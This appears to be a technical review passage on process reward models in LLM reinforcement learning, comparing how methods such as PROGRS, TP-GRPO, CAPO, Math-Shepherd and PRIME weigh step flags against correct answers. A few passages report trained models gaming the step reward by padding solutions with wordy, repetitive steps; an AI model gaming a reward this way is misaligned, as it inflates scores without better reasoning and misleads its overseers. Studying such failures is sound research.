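*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* introduces PROGRS, in which a flag in a correct solution costs part of a bonus. The method gives each solution an overall step score S between 0 and 1, and adds a version of it to the ordinary GRPO advantage:

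A_final = A_answer + λ × S, if the answer is right

A_final = A_answer + λ × (S − mean S of the failed solutions), if the answer is wrong

λ sets the weight of the step scores. To calculate S, PROGRS averages the step scores in blocks of three and marks down any block in which they vary a lot. With the paper's settings, A scores 0.90, B and C score 0.63, and D scores 0.50. Without the markdown for variation, B would score 0.77. A single false rejection between two approved steps is exactly the pattern that this markdown penalizes.

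D is the only failure in the group, so subtracting the mean leaves nothing to add to its advantage. If λ is 1, the advantages are +1.48 for A, +1.21 for B and C, and −1.73 for D. B gets a higher advantage than it would under the answer check alone, and its flag only reduces the bonus.

Centering the scores of failed solutions reduces the bonus for fluent mistakes. In one example from the paper, a model had to maximize a ratio in four variables. It assumed that all four were equal and got 3/4, but the true maximum is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. The argument was tidy and scored 0.736. The failed solutions in its group averaged 0.643, and subtracting that average cut the bonus to 0.093.

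With a 1.5B model and eight samples per problem, PROGRS reached 74.9% on MATH-500, compared with 68.4% for training on answers alone. Without centering, it reached 67.8%, slightly below answer-only training. In another test, with four samples per problem, centering all the scores together instead of only those of the failed samples lowered the MATH-500 result from 74.1% to 63.8%, but slightly improved results on AIME 2024 and AMC.

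The paper explains centering as a way to reduce noise without changing the average update. This can't be right, because the identity it relies on holds for an average over all solutions, and PROGRS subtracts the mean only from the failed ones. A positive bonus for every failure pushes the model toward failing, and centering helps because it removes that push. By the same logic, a positive bonus for every correct solution works mostly as an extra reward for being correct. None of the reported comparisons gives all correct solutions the same bonus, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from ranking A above B and C.

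He, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Good Learners Think Their Thinking*, vary the penalty with the difficulty of the problem. Their method, TP-GRPO, merges consecutive steps with the same verdict into one "thought". In a correct solution, the advantages are:

sound thought: A_answer

flawed thought: A_answer − α × p

Here p is the share of the group's solutions that are correct, and α sets the penalty's strength. TP-GRPO places positive and negative rewards at the ends of alternating thoughts so that they cancel everywhere except in the flawed thoughts. This avoids a problem with the DeepSeekMath version, in which the flag on B's second step also penalized its first step.

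For a correct solution, A_answer equals √((1 − p)/p). If α is 1, the numbers are:

| Share of the group that is correct | A_answer | Penalty | Advantage of a flawed thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8 | +2.65 | 0.125 | +2.52 |
| 4 in 8 | +1.00 | 0.50 | +0.50 |
| 6 in 8 | +0.58 | 0.75 | −0.17 |
| 8 in 8 | 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

On a hard problem, training strongly promotes a flawed thought along with the rest of the solution. Once more than about 68% of the group succeeds, training starts to discourage the flawed thought. Most of this shift comes from GRPO itself, since A_answer falls from 2.65 to zero while the penalty rises by less than 0.9. A fixed penalty would also have its weakest effect on hard problems.

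He and colleagues want the model to explore freely while a problem is hard and to tidy up its reasoning once it can solve the problem. That is a reasonable goal, but the flags may not be most reliable where the penalties are heaviest. In the comparison by Mang and colleagues, Gemini's flags on correct solutions were right much less often on MATH than on the harder OlympiadBench. With a checker like that, TP-GRPO would penalize most heavily where flags are least reliable. The opposite could be true with a checker that raises more false flags on hard problems.

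TP-GRPO also uses an unusual definition of a flawed step. In a correct solution, its checker looks for a place where the model recognizes an error, often marked by a phrase such as "wait", then traces the error back to its source and judges the steps in between. The recognition itself counts as correct, so that training doesn't discourage the model from catching its own mistakes. B and C contain no retractions, so this checker would probably flag neither, and both would get +0.58. B would get the −0.17 in the table only if an ordinary step checker flagged it. In practice TP-GRPO penalizes abandoned attempts, and a correct solution with an unnoticed mistake, such as C, keeps its full reward.

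TP-GRPO averaged 50.1% on five benchmarks with a 1.5B model, against 49.6% for training on answers alone. With a 7B model, it averaged 67.2% against 65.3%. He et al. emphasize efficiency, since the smaller model trained on 700 problems instead of 4,250. But the 700 appears to count only what was left after they filtered out solutions with no step reward, so the model must have sampled more than that.

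They also tested the step rewards for correct and failed solutions separately. Trained with only the rewards for correct solutions, the 1.5B model scored 32.0% on AIME 2024, up from 28.8% before training, and 22.3% on AIME 2025, down from 22.5%. The runs had different lengths and each competition has only 30 problems, so this is weak evidence about whether these rewards help.

### When training still pushes a rescued step down

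A rescued step is a flagged step that escapes some or all of its penalty because the final answer was correct. It can have a positive reward and still get a negative advantage. The clearest example comes from Xie, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CAPO*, who use this reward for each token:

reward = 2 × (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) − 1 × (1 if the step is flagged, otherwise 0)

| | Step not flagged | Step flagged |
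|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | +2 | +1 |
| **Wrong answer** | 0 | −1 |

The penalty is 1 in both rows. A correct answer doesn't shrink it, but the answer reward outweighs it. Xie and colleagues chose the weights so that any solution with a right answer would rank above any with a wrong one.

The flags come from a general-purpose model with 70 or 72 billion parameters, which receives the reference answer and lists the wrong steps. In the main experiments, it wrote four critiques of each solution, and a vote decided which flags to keep. With Qwen2.5-7B and a majority vote, the method averaged 34.8% accuracy on mathematics, compared with 31.2% for GRPO.

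CAPO standardizes the rewards over all tokens in the group. A's four steps each have a reward of 2, B and C have 2, 1, 2 and 2, and D has 0, 0, 0 and −1. If the steps are equally long, the mean is 21/16, or 1.31, and the standard deviation is 0.98. The advantages are:

| | Unflagged steps | Flagged step |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.70 | none |
| B and C | +0.70 | −0.32 |
| D | −1.34 | −2.35 |

B's key step has a reward of +1, which is below the group mean, so training makes the step less likely. It makes the other three steps more likely, though they are routine in a proof like B's.

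This depends on how the rest of the group did. Let C be the answer reward and P the step penalty. Let p be the share of the group's tokens in correct solutions, and φ the share in flagged steps. A flagged step in a correct solution has reward C − P, while the group mean is C × p − P × φ. The step falls below the mean when

P / C > (1 − p) / (1 − φ)

In the tournament group, the right side is 0.25 / 0.81, or about 0.31. With an answer reward of 2, any penalty above 0.62 makes B's key step less likely. CAPO's penalty is 1, which is above that threshold.

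The same flag does much less harm on a hard problem and much more on an easy one. If B were the only correct solution, alongside three copies of D, its flagged step would get +0.77. If the group were only A, B and C, that step would get −2.24, nearly as bad as the flagged mistake in D. Making the penalty smaller wouldn't help, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels its size in such a group. For the override to hold in these groups, a designer has to skip that division or, as VeriGate does, skip the groups.

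Xie and colleagues think step scores are most useful in groups where every solution is correct, since the answer check can't rank those solutions. They report that the step signal matters most late in training, when many solutions succeed. But if the model's reasoning has improved by then, false rejections make up their largest share of flagged steps when CAPO gives them the most influence.

They tested four sizes of penalty with Qwen2.5-1.5B, keeping the answer reward at 2. The accuracies are averages of the results on MATH-500, OlympiadBench and AMC:

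| Step penalty | Reward of B's flagged step | Its advantage | Advantage of D's unflagged steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9 | +0.48 | −1.70 | 29.3% |
| 1 | 1 | −0.32 | −1.34 | 30.2% |
| 2 | 0 | −0.92 | −0.92 | 29.5% |
| 5 | −3 | −1.61 | −0.25 | 26.2% |

With equal weights, a flagged step in a correct solution gets the same reward as an unflagged step in a failed one. With the weights reversed, the flagged step gets a far lower reward than the unflagged one. The model trained with a penalty of 5 learned to write long, simple, correct steps, and its accuracy suffered.

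The results support a ceiling on the penalty but give little evidence about the best value below it. The first three settings have averages within a point of one another, though a penalty of 2 gave the best score on MATH-500, 51.1% compared with 47.6% for a penalty of 1. Only the largest penalty did worse than GRPO without any step penalty, which averaged 28.8% on the same three sets.

The voting experiments give a rough idea of how much false flags affect accuracy. Requiring all four critiques to agree before flagging a step should produce the fewest false flags, and accepting any single critique should produce the most. On mathematics, Llama-3-1B averaged 15.7% with the unanimous vote and 14.0% with any single critique, while Qwen2.5-7B averaged 33.7% and 35.0%. These results suggest that a stricter standard for flags doesn't always improve accuracy. However, a unanimous vote also misses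 more real errors, so these runs can't isolate the harm from false flags.

### Averaging the two signals

A simpler approach is to mix the signals into one reward for the whole solution:

reward = λ × (average step score) + (1 − λ) × (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0)

This appears lenient toward B, whose step scores average 0.7. With equal weights, the rewards are 0.95 for A, 0.85 for B and C, and 0.35 for D. The advantages are +0.85 for A, +0.43 for B and C, and −1.71 for D, so training makes every step of B more likely.

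In practice the rule has done badly. *Beyond Correctness* compared a version of it with GRPO on three models, along with PROF, its own method, which drops the correct solutions with the lowest step scores. The average accuracies over five benchmarks were:

| Model | GRPO | Averaging | PROF (better of two versions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 51.7% |
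| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% |

During training with the averaged reward, the model learned to write wordy, repetitive steps that raised the average score. The variety of its output collapsed, and its solutions kept getting longer. Liu and colleagues also got poor results from averaging, which scored 1.4 to 3.1 points below GRPO on all three of their models. Agrawal and colleagues tried adding the answer reward to every step score, with five different weights, and found no consistent improvement.

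Under this formula, padding a solution with obvious steps can raise its reward without improving the reasoning. In a four-step solution, one score of 0.1 among scores of 0.9 brings the average down to 0.7. Adding sixteen obvious steps that each score 0.9 raises the average to 0.86, though the doubtful step is unchanged. Padding has the most effect in groups where every answer is right, because even a tiny difference in the average then determines the advantages.

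PROF used the same step checker and improved on GRPO, so the checker's scores had some value. One likely reason is that PROF uses the scores only to choose which solutions to train on. Padding can help a solution get selected, but it doesn't increase the reward after that. PROF's filter would still drop B first, because B's average is below A's. But a dropped solution has no direct effect on training, while a negative advantage makes a solution's steps less likely.

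The weights can also determine whether training promotes B. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) uses the share of correct steps as the step reward and sets up three mixtures, with 90%, 50% and 10% of the weight on that reward. In the tournament group, B's advantage would be −0.26, +0.39 and +0.56, respectively.

Some reward rules do the opposite of an override and require both a correct answer and clean steps. In *StructReward* (2026), a correct answer earns 0.25, and most of the remaining reward depends on having both that answer and steps that match a reference. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) gives no step bonus for a correct guess without reasoning.

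### Why no rule can separate B from C

The table below shows the advantages each rule gives the tournament group. The last column is for a group without D, where every answer is right. PROGRS uses λ = 1 and TP-GRPO uses α = 1. The TP-GRPO row assumes that an ordinary step checker supplied the flags.

| Rule | Flagged step in B and C | Other steps in B and C | Last step of D | Flagged step in B and C, without D |
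|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest step score only | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.71 |
| Answer check only | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0 |
| VeriGate | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0 |
| VPPO | +0.16 | +0.16 | −0.84 | 0 |
| PROGRS | +1.21 | +1.21 | −1.73 | +0.63 |
| TP-GRPO | −0.17 | +0.58 | −1.73 | −1.00 |
| CAPO | −0.32 | +0.70 | −2.35 | −2.24 |
| Averaging, equal weights | +0.43 | +0.43 | −1.71 | −0.71 |

The signs are easier to compare than the sizes, because VPPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation and PROGRS adds its bonus after dividing. But a positive sign doesn't necessarily mean that training makes a solution more likely. In the group without D, PROGRS gives A +0.90 and B and C +0.63 each. A model can't make all of its solutions more likely at once, so an amount that every solution receives has no effect on average, and only the preference for A over B and C remains.

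B and C have the same values in every cell, and would under any weights or formula, because both give every rule the same answer and step scores.

The argument also applies to rules that use the group's mean or success rate, because both solutions are in the same group. It also applies to a rule that another model learned from data, as long as its only inputs are the answer check and the step scores. A randomized rule could reward B more than C in one draw, but not on average. If the flagged steps in B and C differ in length, the penalty affects more tokens in one solution than in the other, but length doesn't indicate which step is valid.

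The designer can only choose one treatment for both. Let q be the chance that a flagged solution with a correct answer is flawed. Let h_B be the harm from penalizing a sound solution and h_C the harm from letting a flawed one through. The penalty does less expected harm than the override when

q × h_C > (1 − q) × h_B

which is the same as q > h_B / (h_B + h_C). If the two harms are equal, the flags need to be right more than half the time. If letting C through is twice as harmful as penalizing B, one time in three is enough. None of the experiments with these rules measured h_B or h_C. They mostly measured accuracy on benchmarks, which can't show whether a model lost an unusual method that it could do without on the test.

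Besides a second reading of step 2, a designer could try to improve the step scores, for instance by retraining the checker on outcomes, or have the checker output a measure of uncertainty with each score. The PROGRS checker already gives a low, a middle and a high estimate for every step, but the reward rule uses only the middle one.

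## Using correct outcomes to train the step checker itself

A designer who doubts a checker's flags can also change the checker by using correct answers to help decide which steps it learns to approve. Part of the override then happens before the checker scores a solution. Many published step checkers work this way because checking answers costs far less than paying people to label steps.

### Labels from sampled continuations

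In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. A language model, the "completer", samples continuations from each step. The hard label is 1 if any continuation reaches the correct answer and 0 otherwise. The soft label is the fraction of continuations that reach it. With eight continuations per step, they labeled about 440,000 solutions without human graders.

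Here is how three steps from the tournament group might fare, with invented counts:

| Step | Valid? | Successes out of 8 | Hard label | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, step 2: as many games as eliminations | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0.125 |
| C, step 2: 31 players with one more game each | No | 7 | 1 | 0.875 |
| D, step 4: no games remain, so 62 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B's key step passes under the hard label even though the completer could rarely finish the argument, and nobody had to recognize the argument as valid. But C's false step also passes, because a completer that adds 32 and 31 gets 63. The soft label is worse here because it measures how easily the completer reaches 63 from each step, so it ranks C's step far above B's.

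Sampling more continuations lowers the risk of rejecting a valid step like B's. If each of N continuations succeeds with probability s, the chance of a hard label of 1 is

1 − (1 − s)^N

A step from which the completer reaches the correct answer 5% of the time passes 34% of the time with 8 continuations and 96% of the time with 64, whether the step is valid or false. Wang and colleagues saw this problem when they labeled 160 steps from grade-school problems by hand. Hard labels agreed with the human labels 86% of the time with four continuations. Agreement fell with more continuations, which they attributed to wrongly accepted steps.

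The completer's labels also got markedly worse when its training data left out the questions being labeled. Wang and colleagues infer that a completer should be trained on the questions beforehand. That probably helps it continue from valid steps, but a model that has memorized an answer can also produce it after a false step, as in the "Miracle Steps" that Mang and colleagues found.

When a solution ends correctly, the text after each step is a successful continuation from that step. If the labeler counted that text, every step would get a hard label of 1, and the correct answer would completely override any rejection. Math-Shepherd counts only newly sampled continuations, so it can still reject a step in a correct solution. FreePRM, which is included in the survey by Zheng and colleagues, skips sampling and derives its training labels from whether the answer was correct.

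*From Static to Dynamic* (2025) defends soft labels by arguing that uncertain estimates, near 0.5, influence the checker less. But B's label of 0.125 is far enough from 0.5 to push the checker fairly strongly towards scoring the step low. The same label could go to a step that is probably wrong or to one that is right but hard to continue.

### How sampled labels compare with other judgments

Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, trained checkers on sampled labels, on a large model's judgments and on human labels. The human labels came from the OpenAI dataset described by Lightman and colleagues. Sampled labels led to far more false flags on olympiad problems than the other two kinds. They also did badly on flawed successes:

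| Source of labels | Training solutions | Score on ProcessBench | Errors located in flawed successes | Accuracy when picking from 8 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 3.8% | 64.3% |
| Sampled, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 22.2% | 65.9% |
| Model as judge, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 26.2% | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 38.2% | 64.9% |

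The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one for locating the first error in flawed solutions and one for accepting sound solutions. It is also called F1, but it is not the F1 calculated from the share of flags that are correct. The last column counts only right answers, and the order is nearly reversed there. A team that tested checkers only by having them pick solutions would have chosen sampled labels, although a simple majority vote scored 66.2%, higher than all four.

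Sampled labels are noisy partly because a continuation can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Among solutions from a 7B Qwen model that reached the correct answer, human reviewers found reasoning errors in 5.1% on GSM8K, 11.9% on MATH, 27.4% on OlympiadBench and 43.4% on Omni-MATH. On the hardest problems, a correct final answer is therefore weak evidence that the continuation's own steps are right, and weaker evidence that the step it started from is right.

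Before any filtering, step checkers trained on soft labels and on hard labels both scored 40.2 on ProcessBench. Zhang and colleagues also tried requiring more than one successful continuation for a positive label. Raising the threshold never improved the score, which was 29.5 at the strictest threshold they tried. If a team has to use sampled labels, requiring only one successful continuation seems to work best.

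### Keeping only the labels that agree

To address this, the Qwen team had a 72B model judge every step and kept a solution only if the model and the sampled labels agreed on where the error was. This consensus filter cut 860,000 solutions to about 350,000. The resulting checker scored 46.3, close to the 46.5 from training on the judge's labels for the full set and well above the 40.1 from sampled labels. In a larger run, filtering cut 3 million samples to 1.5 million and raised the score with hard labels from 40.2 to 66.5. With soft labels, the score rose only to 49.3.

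The filter discards exactly those steps on which the judge and the continuations disagree. It drops B if the judge rejects the elimination argument but a continuation from it succeeds, and C if the judge catches the false step but the continuations still reach 63. The checker is therefore never trained on the conflict that an override is meant to settle, and has to extrapolate from easier cases.

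The 7B checker that Qwen trained on filtered data seems to extrapolate fairly well about errors. On 161 flawed successes from OlympiadBench, it located the error 48.4% of the time, compared with 31.7% for the checker trained on human labels. But it also flagged 14.5% of sound solutions to problems from that set, compared with 12.7%. Dividing the first rate by the second shows that a flag from the filtered checker multiplies the odds of a flaw by at least 3.3, compared with at least 2.5 for the human-labeled checker. These are minimums because the first rate excludes flawed solutions that a checker flagged at the wrong step. The filter therefore made flags more informative by catching more errors, but it did not reduce false flags on sound solutions like B.

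*SPRM* (2026) applies a similar filter to single steps. It estimates how much each step contributed to the outcome and uses that estimate as a label only if a second, counterfactual signal has the same sign. Steps that this filter drops are still covered by a further label, based on comparing solutions with one another.

### Step checkers that end up judging the answer

A checker trained or selected for its ability to find right answers may stop checking steps. Zhang and colleagues looked at where eleven checkers gave their lowest score in each solution. Four of them gave it to the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions, and the highest share was 54.6%.

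Zhang and colleagues see this as a shift from judging the process to judging the outcome. The measure is rough, because a solution like D should get a low final score. The source of the labels doesn't explain the differences, since Math-Shepherd's own checker had a share of 44.5%, while one that Qwen trained on the same dataset had 9.8%.

The shift matters for overrides because a checker that mostly grades the final answer will reject few steps in correct solutions. Overrides will then rarely be needed, and there will be little reason to use the checker.

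The choice of which step score to use can have the same effect. For the checker trained on 860,000 solutions with sampled labels, picking solutions by their last step score gave 66.7% accuracy, compared with 64.1% for the lowest step score. Each score from such a checker estimates the chance of eventual success, so the last one reflects the whole solution. In B and C, little could still go wrong by the last step, so both would probably get a high last score whatever score the checker gave step 2, which makes using the last score close to an override.

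### Learning step scores from whole solutions

Newer methods learn step scores from whether each solution reached the correct answer. B's correct answer counts in its favor, even if no completer could have continued from its second step.

PRIME builds on *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024). It trains a copy of a language model to tell right solutions from wrong ones, and defines the reward of a solution as

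R = log (probability of the text under the trained copy / probability under the original model)

The logarithm splits into one term per token, and the terms within a step sum to the step's reward. *rePIRL* (2026) identifies this exact split as an assumption of PRIME. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME updates the copy during reinforcement learning, using the batch of solutions the copy is about to score, and combines the step rewards with the answer reward.

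Training turns R into a predicted chance of success, σ(R), and compares it with the actual outcome. Since R is a sum, a correct answer raises every step's reward by the same amount, 1 − σ(R), and a wrong answer lowers every step's reward by σ(R). At the start R is zero, so both amounts are 0.5. A step with a low reward will therefore come to be accepted if solutions containing it succeed more often than the copy predicts. This can begin with the next batch. However, the reward for B's key step rises no faster than the rewards for its routine steps, and the reward for C's false step rises just as fast.

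Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, object that such uniform credit makes it hard to tell an error from the sound steps around it. Training a checker only on outcomes also evidently doesn't guarantee that it will accept correct solutions. An implicit checker of this kind that they trained, without PRIME's continuing updates, flagged 79% of the sound solutions to OlympiadBench problems.

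Conditional Reward Modeling links the steps to the outcome differently. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, have the checker estimate h_t, the chance that step t is where the solution enters a "wrong state", given that it hasn't done so before. The chance that a solution with T steps ends correctly is then

S = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_T)

and each step earns a reward of log(1 − h_t). For a correct solution, training minimizes −log S, which lowers h for every step. For a wrong one, it lowers S and raises h at the first wrong step, which the dataset has to identify.

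A state is defined as wrong if the solution can no longer reach the right answer from it. By that definition, C's second step is not wrong, because C reached 63. The score is therefore defined so that a correct final answer overrides every rejected step in the solution.

This rule clears a flag quickly. If the checker gives B's second step an h of 0.9 and the other steps 0.1, training pushes the flagged step's h down nine times as hard as each of the others' (measured on the log-odds of h). Leaving aside the term that lowers S in wrong solutions, h settles near the fraction of cases in which the step is labeled as the first error. If a step appears in nine correct solutions and is the first error in one wrong solution, that fraction is 10%. But the checker learns from Math-Shepherd's data before reinforcement learning begins, so a false rejection that first appears during reinforcement learning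 stays until someone retrains the checker.

In reinforcement learning with a 7B model, the method averaged 48.5% over six benchmarks without an answer check, compared with 43.7% for the answer check alone and 49.7% for both together. Four AIME 2024 problems account for nearly half of the gap between the method alone and the answer check alone. Runs with ordinary step checkers collapsed into long, repetitive text, but training with this method did not. The paper attributes this to more precise credit assignment, but a simpler explanation may be that the step reward, log(1 − h_t), is never positive, so extra steps can't add reward.

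The method also depends on knowing where the errors are. Without the term that locates the first wrong step, accuracy when picking from 128 solutions fell from 56.6% to 38.2%. Those locations come from Math-Shepherd's sampled labels, so the completer still influences which steps the checker learns to reject.

The Weakest Link method of Jia and colleagues needs only the final answers. Its checker estimates p_t, the chance that the solution contains an error by step t, and combines the estimates into one prediction for the whole solution:

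p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_Tp_T

w_t = e^(p_t/α) / (e^(p₁/α) + … + e^(p_T/α))

The steps the checker doubts most get the most weight, and a smaller α increases their share. Training compares p with whether the answer was wrong. Jia and colleagues first tried using only the highest p_t, but the checker soon gave near-zero estimates for every step except the last. Spreading the weight across steps keeps the checker from drifting this far toward judging the answer instead of the steps.

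When the answer is right, the heaviest push toward acceptance goes to the steps the checker doubts most. For estimates of 0.9 and 0.1, the ratio between the two pushes is e^(0.8/α). The three methods compare as follows:

| Method | Push on B's flagged step, relative to its first step | When the checker learns |
|---|---|---|
| PRIME | 1 | During reinforcement learning, on every batch |
| Conditional Reward Modeling | 9 | Beforehand |
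| Weakest Link, α = 1 | 2.2 | Beforehand |
| Weakest Link, α = 0.2 | 55 | Beforehand |

The ratios show which step benefits most from a correct answer. The number of correct solutions needed to clear a flag also depends on the learning rate and on how often the step appears. Jia and colleagues suggest that their checker would suit continued updates during reinforcement learning because it needs no sampled continuations, but they leave this to future work.

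The Weakest Link checker, trained on Math-Shepherd's solutions and final answers, averaged 40.2 on ProcessBench. A checker trained on Math-Shepherd's step labels for the same solutions scored 27.8. The Weakest Link checker is still weak on hard problems. On OlympiadBench, it located the first error in 15.4% of flawed solutions and wrongly flagged an error in 13.9% of sound ones.

Jia and colleagues prove that, for a small enough α, the ideal checker under their objective classifies every step correctly. The proof assumes that a solution labeled correct contains no errors, and they acknowledge that flawed successes break this assumption. To test how much this matters, they replaced up to 20% of the correct solutions in a human-labeled dataset with flawed ones still labeled "correct". The score fell only from 64.3 to 62.0.

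This is reassuring about scattered mislabeling, but C is a harder case because its mistake leads to the right answer every time. The errors in the test came from an ordinary collection of flawed solutions, so similar errors presumably also appeared in solutions labeled wrong, and the checker could still learn to reject them. If a mistake appears only in solutions labeled correct, the data contains no evidence against it.

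### Changing the checker or changing the reward

An override in the reward rule corrects the reward for one solution at a time and leaves the checker unchanged. Suppose the model uses B's argument for a tournament with 50 players but subtracts incorrectly at the end and answers 48. The override doesn't apply because the answer is wrong, and the old checker flags the elimination argument again. A retrained checker could approve that step and flag only the subtraction. It could also approve the argument in problems with no known answer, where a reward rule based on correct answers can't be used.

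C's mistake carries over in the same way. A checker that has learned to accept "31 players with one more game each" may also accept it when the question is how many games the champion plays. The model would then answer two instead of six. The answer check catches this if there is a reference answer, but in a proof or an open question, the checker's approval may be the only signal.

Once the step checker is retrained on final answers, its scores are no longer independent of the answer check, so adding the two together partly counts the same evidence twice. Each update also changes the rates of correct and false flags, so a team that used the old rates to choose its penalty would have to measure them again.

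A fixed checker can become less useful as the model improves. When Wang and colleagues used their checker to choose among 256 solutions from a 7B model, it scored 37.3% on MATH-500, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote. After reinforcement learning had improved the model, the checker scored 41.1% and the majority vote 42.3%. Updating the checker during training, as PRIME does, may avoid this. But the checker will learn to accept an unusual method only if the method keeps appearing in correct solutions, and penalties from the early checker could make the method rare before that happens.

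Finally, retraining the checker makes the override hard to see. With a reward rule, the training log can include B's step score of 0.1, the correct answer and the canceled penalty. After retraining, the log includes only a score of 0.9, and a reader can't tell whether the checker now recognizes the argument or has only learned that such solutions tend to reach correct answers. To keep the change visible, a team can save the original checker, score the same solutions with both versions and read the steps where the scores differ.

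## Making the step checker abstain on steps it cannot judge

An ordinary step checker scores every step, including steps unlike anything in its training data. When it gives B's elimination argument a score of 0.1, a designer can't tell whether the checker was trained on many similar steps that failed or on almost no similar steps. A checker abstains when it neither rewards nor penalizes a step because its estimate is unreliable. This requires a measure of the checker's uncertainty and a reward rule that uses the measure sensibly. Researchers have tested uncertainty measures far more than these reward rules.

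### The neutral label in PRM800K

PRM800K, the set of human step labels that Lightman and colleagues released, includes a neutral label, which is an early form of abstention. It marks ambiguous steps, such as a subtly misleading step or a poor suggestion that is technically valid. The team could then wait until they used the checker to decide whether to count neutral steps as positive or negative.

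The instructions to labelers defined "neutral" differently from the paper's description. A neutral step had to be reasonable, correct and easy to verify. A positive step also had to make progress toward the solution, and every other step was negative. If a labeler couldn't easily verify B's second step, the paper's description suggests a neutral label, but the instructions required a negative one. So a neutral label probably often meant that a step was correct but unhelpful, not that it was impossible to judge.

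Labelers also saw the correct final answer, because it could help them clear up their own misunderstandings. Someone who doubted B's argument could see that it led to the right number and reconsider. So the right answer could affect the checker's training labels before anyone designed an override.

The trained checker gives each label a probability. If a step gets 0.3 for positive, 0.5 for neutral and 0.2 for negative, its score is 0.8 when neutral counts as positive and 0.3 when neutral counts as negative. Counting neutral as positive worked best for selecting solutions, but this is weak evidence about how to treat uncertain steps, since neutral steps were supposed to be correct. Adding the positive and neutral probabilities also hides whether a step is probably positive or probably neutral.

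### Predicting how reliable a score is

A checker trained on sampled continuations may give a step 0.5 because there is good evidence that half of the continuations succeed, so a middling score doesn't mean that the checker cannot judge the step. To abstain, the checker needs a second number that estimates how reliable the score is.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, introduce BetaPRM, which outputs two numbers for each step. The mean μ is the estimated chance that the solution will end correctly, and the concentration κ expresses how reliable that estimate is. Together they define a Beta distribution, a curve over the possible success rates from 0 to 1, with standard deviation

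σ = √(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1))

The training data records how many of 16 sampled continuations from each step reached the right answer. An ordinary checker learns to match the fraction that succeeded. BetaPRM learns to give the observed count a high probability, which rewards confidence only when the mean is accurate. The table compares two estimates with the same mean of 0.2:

| | κ = 4 | κ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
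| Standard deviation | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Probability of 3 successes in 16 | 10% | 23% |
| Probability of 12 successes in 16 | 1.0% | 0.002% |

The confident estimate does better if three continuations succeed, which is close to the predicted rate, but hundreds of times worse if twelve succeed. An additional training term lowers κ when the mean is far from the observed fraction.

Li and colleagues trained BetaPRM on problems with images and used it to pick the best of 16 solutions. Across four base models, average accuracy was 1.3 to 3.4 points higher than with a standard checker. BetaPRM detected wrong steps about as well as the standard checker. The accuracy gain can't be credited to κ alone, because BetaPRM had a different training objective and its selection rule also penalized solutions with many uncertain steps.

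The main weakness for an override is that κ comes from the same training data as μ. Training lowers κ on the kinds of steps where μ tends to be wrong, so if no training solution resembles B's argument, nothing in training makes κ low for it.

### When the trained model differs from the one that supplied the labels

A score can also be wrong because it describes the wrong model. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split a checker's error into two parts:

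score − S_new = (score − S_old) + (S_old − S_new)

S_old is the success rate, from a given step, of the model that sampled the continuations for the checker's labels. S_new is the success rate, from the same step, of the model that now uses the checker. The first part is the checker's own error, and the second is the mismatch between the two models.

Suppose the old model reaches the correct answer from B's second step one time in eight, and the new model does so six times in eight. A checker that scores the step at 0.125 is exactly right for the old model but 0.625 too low for the new one. More labels from the old model would only increase the checker's confidence in 0.125.

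Qiao and colleagues studied the opposite mismatch, in which a strong model supplied the labels and a weaker one used the checker. The checker's scores were too high on average, especially on unfamiliar problems, so their method, BayesianPRM, is biased toward low scores. Reinforcement learning can reverse the mismatch, because a model that starts out weaker than the label source may overtake it. The bias toward low scores would then make the error worse.

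BayesianPRM attaches several scoring heads to one shared language model. A second network, trained on held-out continuation counts, estimates which heads to trust for each step. The method then multiplies each head's weight by e^(−r/β), where r is the head's score and β sets how strongly the method favors low scores. Disagreement between heads therefore lowers the final score. When β is 0.5, two equally trusted heads that give 0.2 and 0.8 produce a final score of 0.34, while two that both give 0.5 produce 0.5.

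Qiao and colleagues compared the predicted success rates with the results of 16 new continuations per step. These are averages over four benchmarks:

| Checker | Brier score | Expected calibration error | Accuracy when picking from 16 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.209 | 0.257 | 55.0% |
| BetaPRM | 0.225 | 0.286 | 55.7% |
| BayesianPRM | 0.173 | 0.186 | 56.5% |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted and observed success rates. The calibration error is the average gap between them after grouping steps with similar predictions. Lower is better for both. BetaPRM picked slightly better solutions than the standard checker even though its success estimates were less accurate. The comparison tested only BetaPRM's mean, so κ could still be useful. BayesianPRM had the best estimates, but they were off by about 19 percentage points, which is a lot for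 a rule that depends on whether a score can be trusted.

### Judging the same step several times

Another way to measure uncertainty is to have the checker judge a step repeatedly and see whether the verdict changes. Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, had a 72B model write ten critiques of each step, each ending with a verdict on whether the step contained an error. Let p be the combined probability of an error. The uncertainty is the entropy of the verdict:

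H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

With natural logarithms, this is 0.69 when p is 0.5, 0.33 when p is 0.1 or 0.9, and close to zero when all the critiques firmly agree.

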